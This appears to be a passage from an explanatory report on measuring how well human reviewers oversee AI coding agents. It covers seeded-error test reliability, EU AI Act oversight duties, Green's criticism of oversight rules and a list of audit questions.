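**Comparing individuals.** Ranking developers takes far more tests than checking the team. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, should be at least 0.7 for a first indication and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for someone. In Buser and colleagues' data, reaching 0.7 took an average of 125 inserted threats per screener, reaching 0.8 took 214 and reaching 0.9 took 481. The number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, probably because most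 screeners were by then close to the maximum score.

The researchers found that the Spearman–Brown formula accurately predicts how reliability changes with test length. If a test has reliability r, one k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Cutting a test from 125 items to 20 makes k = 0.16, so reliability drops from 0.7 to about 0.27. If developers vary as much as screeners do, nearly three quarters of the variation in their scores on 20 seeded errors would be noise, so a manager shouldn't use those scores to discipline anyone.

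### Cheaper signals

A team can find some warning signs in its logs without planting any faults. A 1,500-word plan takes about six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a developer who approves it after 40 seconds hasn't read it all, unless they had seen an earlier version. A long decision time is much weaker evidence that someone read the plan, because it may have been open on the screen while they were at lunch. A team that sets a minimum review time will mostly teach people to wait before they click.

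The share of recommended options that developers take is similarly ambiguous unless the team randomises the label.

Written reasons are useful when they contain something the agent didn't supply, such as "the accountant exports this table on Fridays". But they can hide how someone reached a decision. In the farming study, most participants repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

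Of these signals, only faults found later measure actual damage, and they are worth tracing back to the approval that let them through. But they take time to appear, so the billing plan that worked only in euros would count as a success until the first Japanese customer subscribed. The number of faults could also fall because the agent has improved, even though the reviewing has got worse.

### What Article 14 requires

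The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An agent that adds billing to a web shop is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants could be.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can "effectively" oversee such a system while it is in use. The system's provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to stop the system safely. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

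These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

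Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't say how to show that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI too much. This is quick, but a company could tick that box after showing a short video. The auditor could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect its errors. This gives evidence of how well they perform, but it takes expertise and money. The result also may not apply elsewhere, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test where the checklist leaves doubt. If an agent already logs its requests, deliberately planting errors among them would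 make such a test fairly cheap.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that oversight rules can do harm. Green's survey of 41 policies found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask. The rules then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm, point to the person who reviews its output, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Without the rules, the agency might have had to show that the algorithm was good enough to use.

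Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm.

One reply is that the law now requires more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with an older EU rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might appear to satisfy that older rule with a reviewer who rubber-stamps everything. The European Commission's draft guidelines also make it harder to use a reviewer as a loophole. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they make clear that a system remains high-risk even if a person is involved.

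Regulators have also accepted part of the criticism. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns that oversight can't make up for bad design. A system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be used until its makers have fixed it.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they divide it into layers. One person corrects single outputs, another looks for patterns across many decisions and can have the system redesigned, and a third enforces rules and contracts. Someone in the second layer might notice that the agent keeps confusing test servers with live ones, which a developer answering one prompt at a time could easily miss. Gaube and colleagues also accept that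 poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

These replies improve the rules on paper, but they don't show that overseers catch errors. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, which is close to Green's worry. His criticism still applies wherever nobody has measured how many errors overseers catch. Requiring public approval makes more sense for a welfare agency than for a web shop's coding agent, but requiring evidence before adoption makes sense for both.

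### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should ask for records as well as descriptions. The following questions draw on the regulators' checklists and the problems above:

1. **How many seeded errors did reviewers catch, out of how many, and how many good requests did they refuse?** A percentage without the number of tests is not enough.
2. **Who chose the faults, and had the reviewers seen them before?** The auditor should plant a few new ones. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information.
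3. **How many requests does each person handle in a shift, and what else are they doing?** The EDPS recommends a maximum workload and no other tasks during oversight. A developer who supervises an agent alongside their own work fails the second condition from the start.
4. **Can the reviewer overrule the system in every case?** *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks whether people can change outputs beyond a few predefined exceptions.
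5. **When did someone last stop the whole system, and how did their manager react?** The EDPS wants operators to be able to do this without fear of reprisal.
6. **What were the last ten refusals, why did people make them, and what changed afterwards?** The ICO expects a log with reasons. If the same fault appears five times, nobody is acting on the log.
7. **Which actions ran without reaching a person, and who has looked at a sample of them?** The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate.
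8. **Can the reviewers still do the work without the system?** The EDPS recommends testing this periodically.
9. **What would the company do if the catch rate turned out to be 20%?** If it would only order more training, the auditor should ask why the agent still has access to anything that a missed error could destroy.
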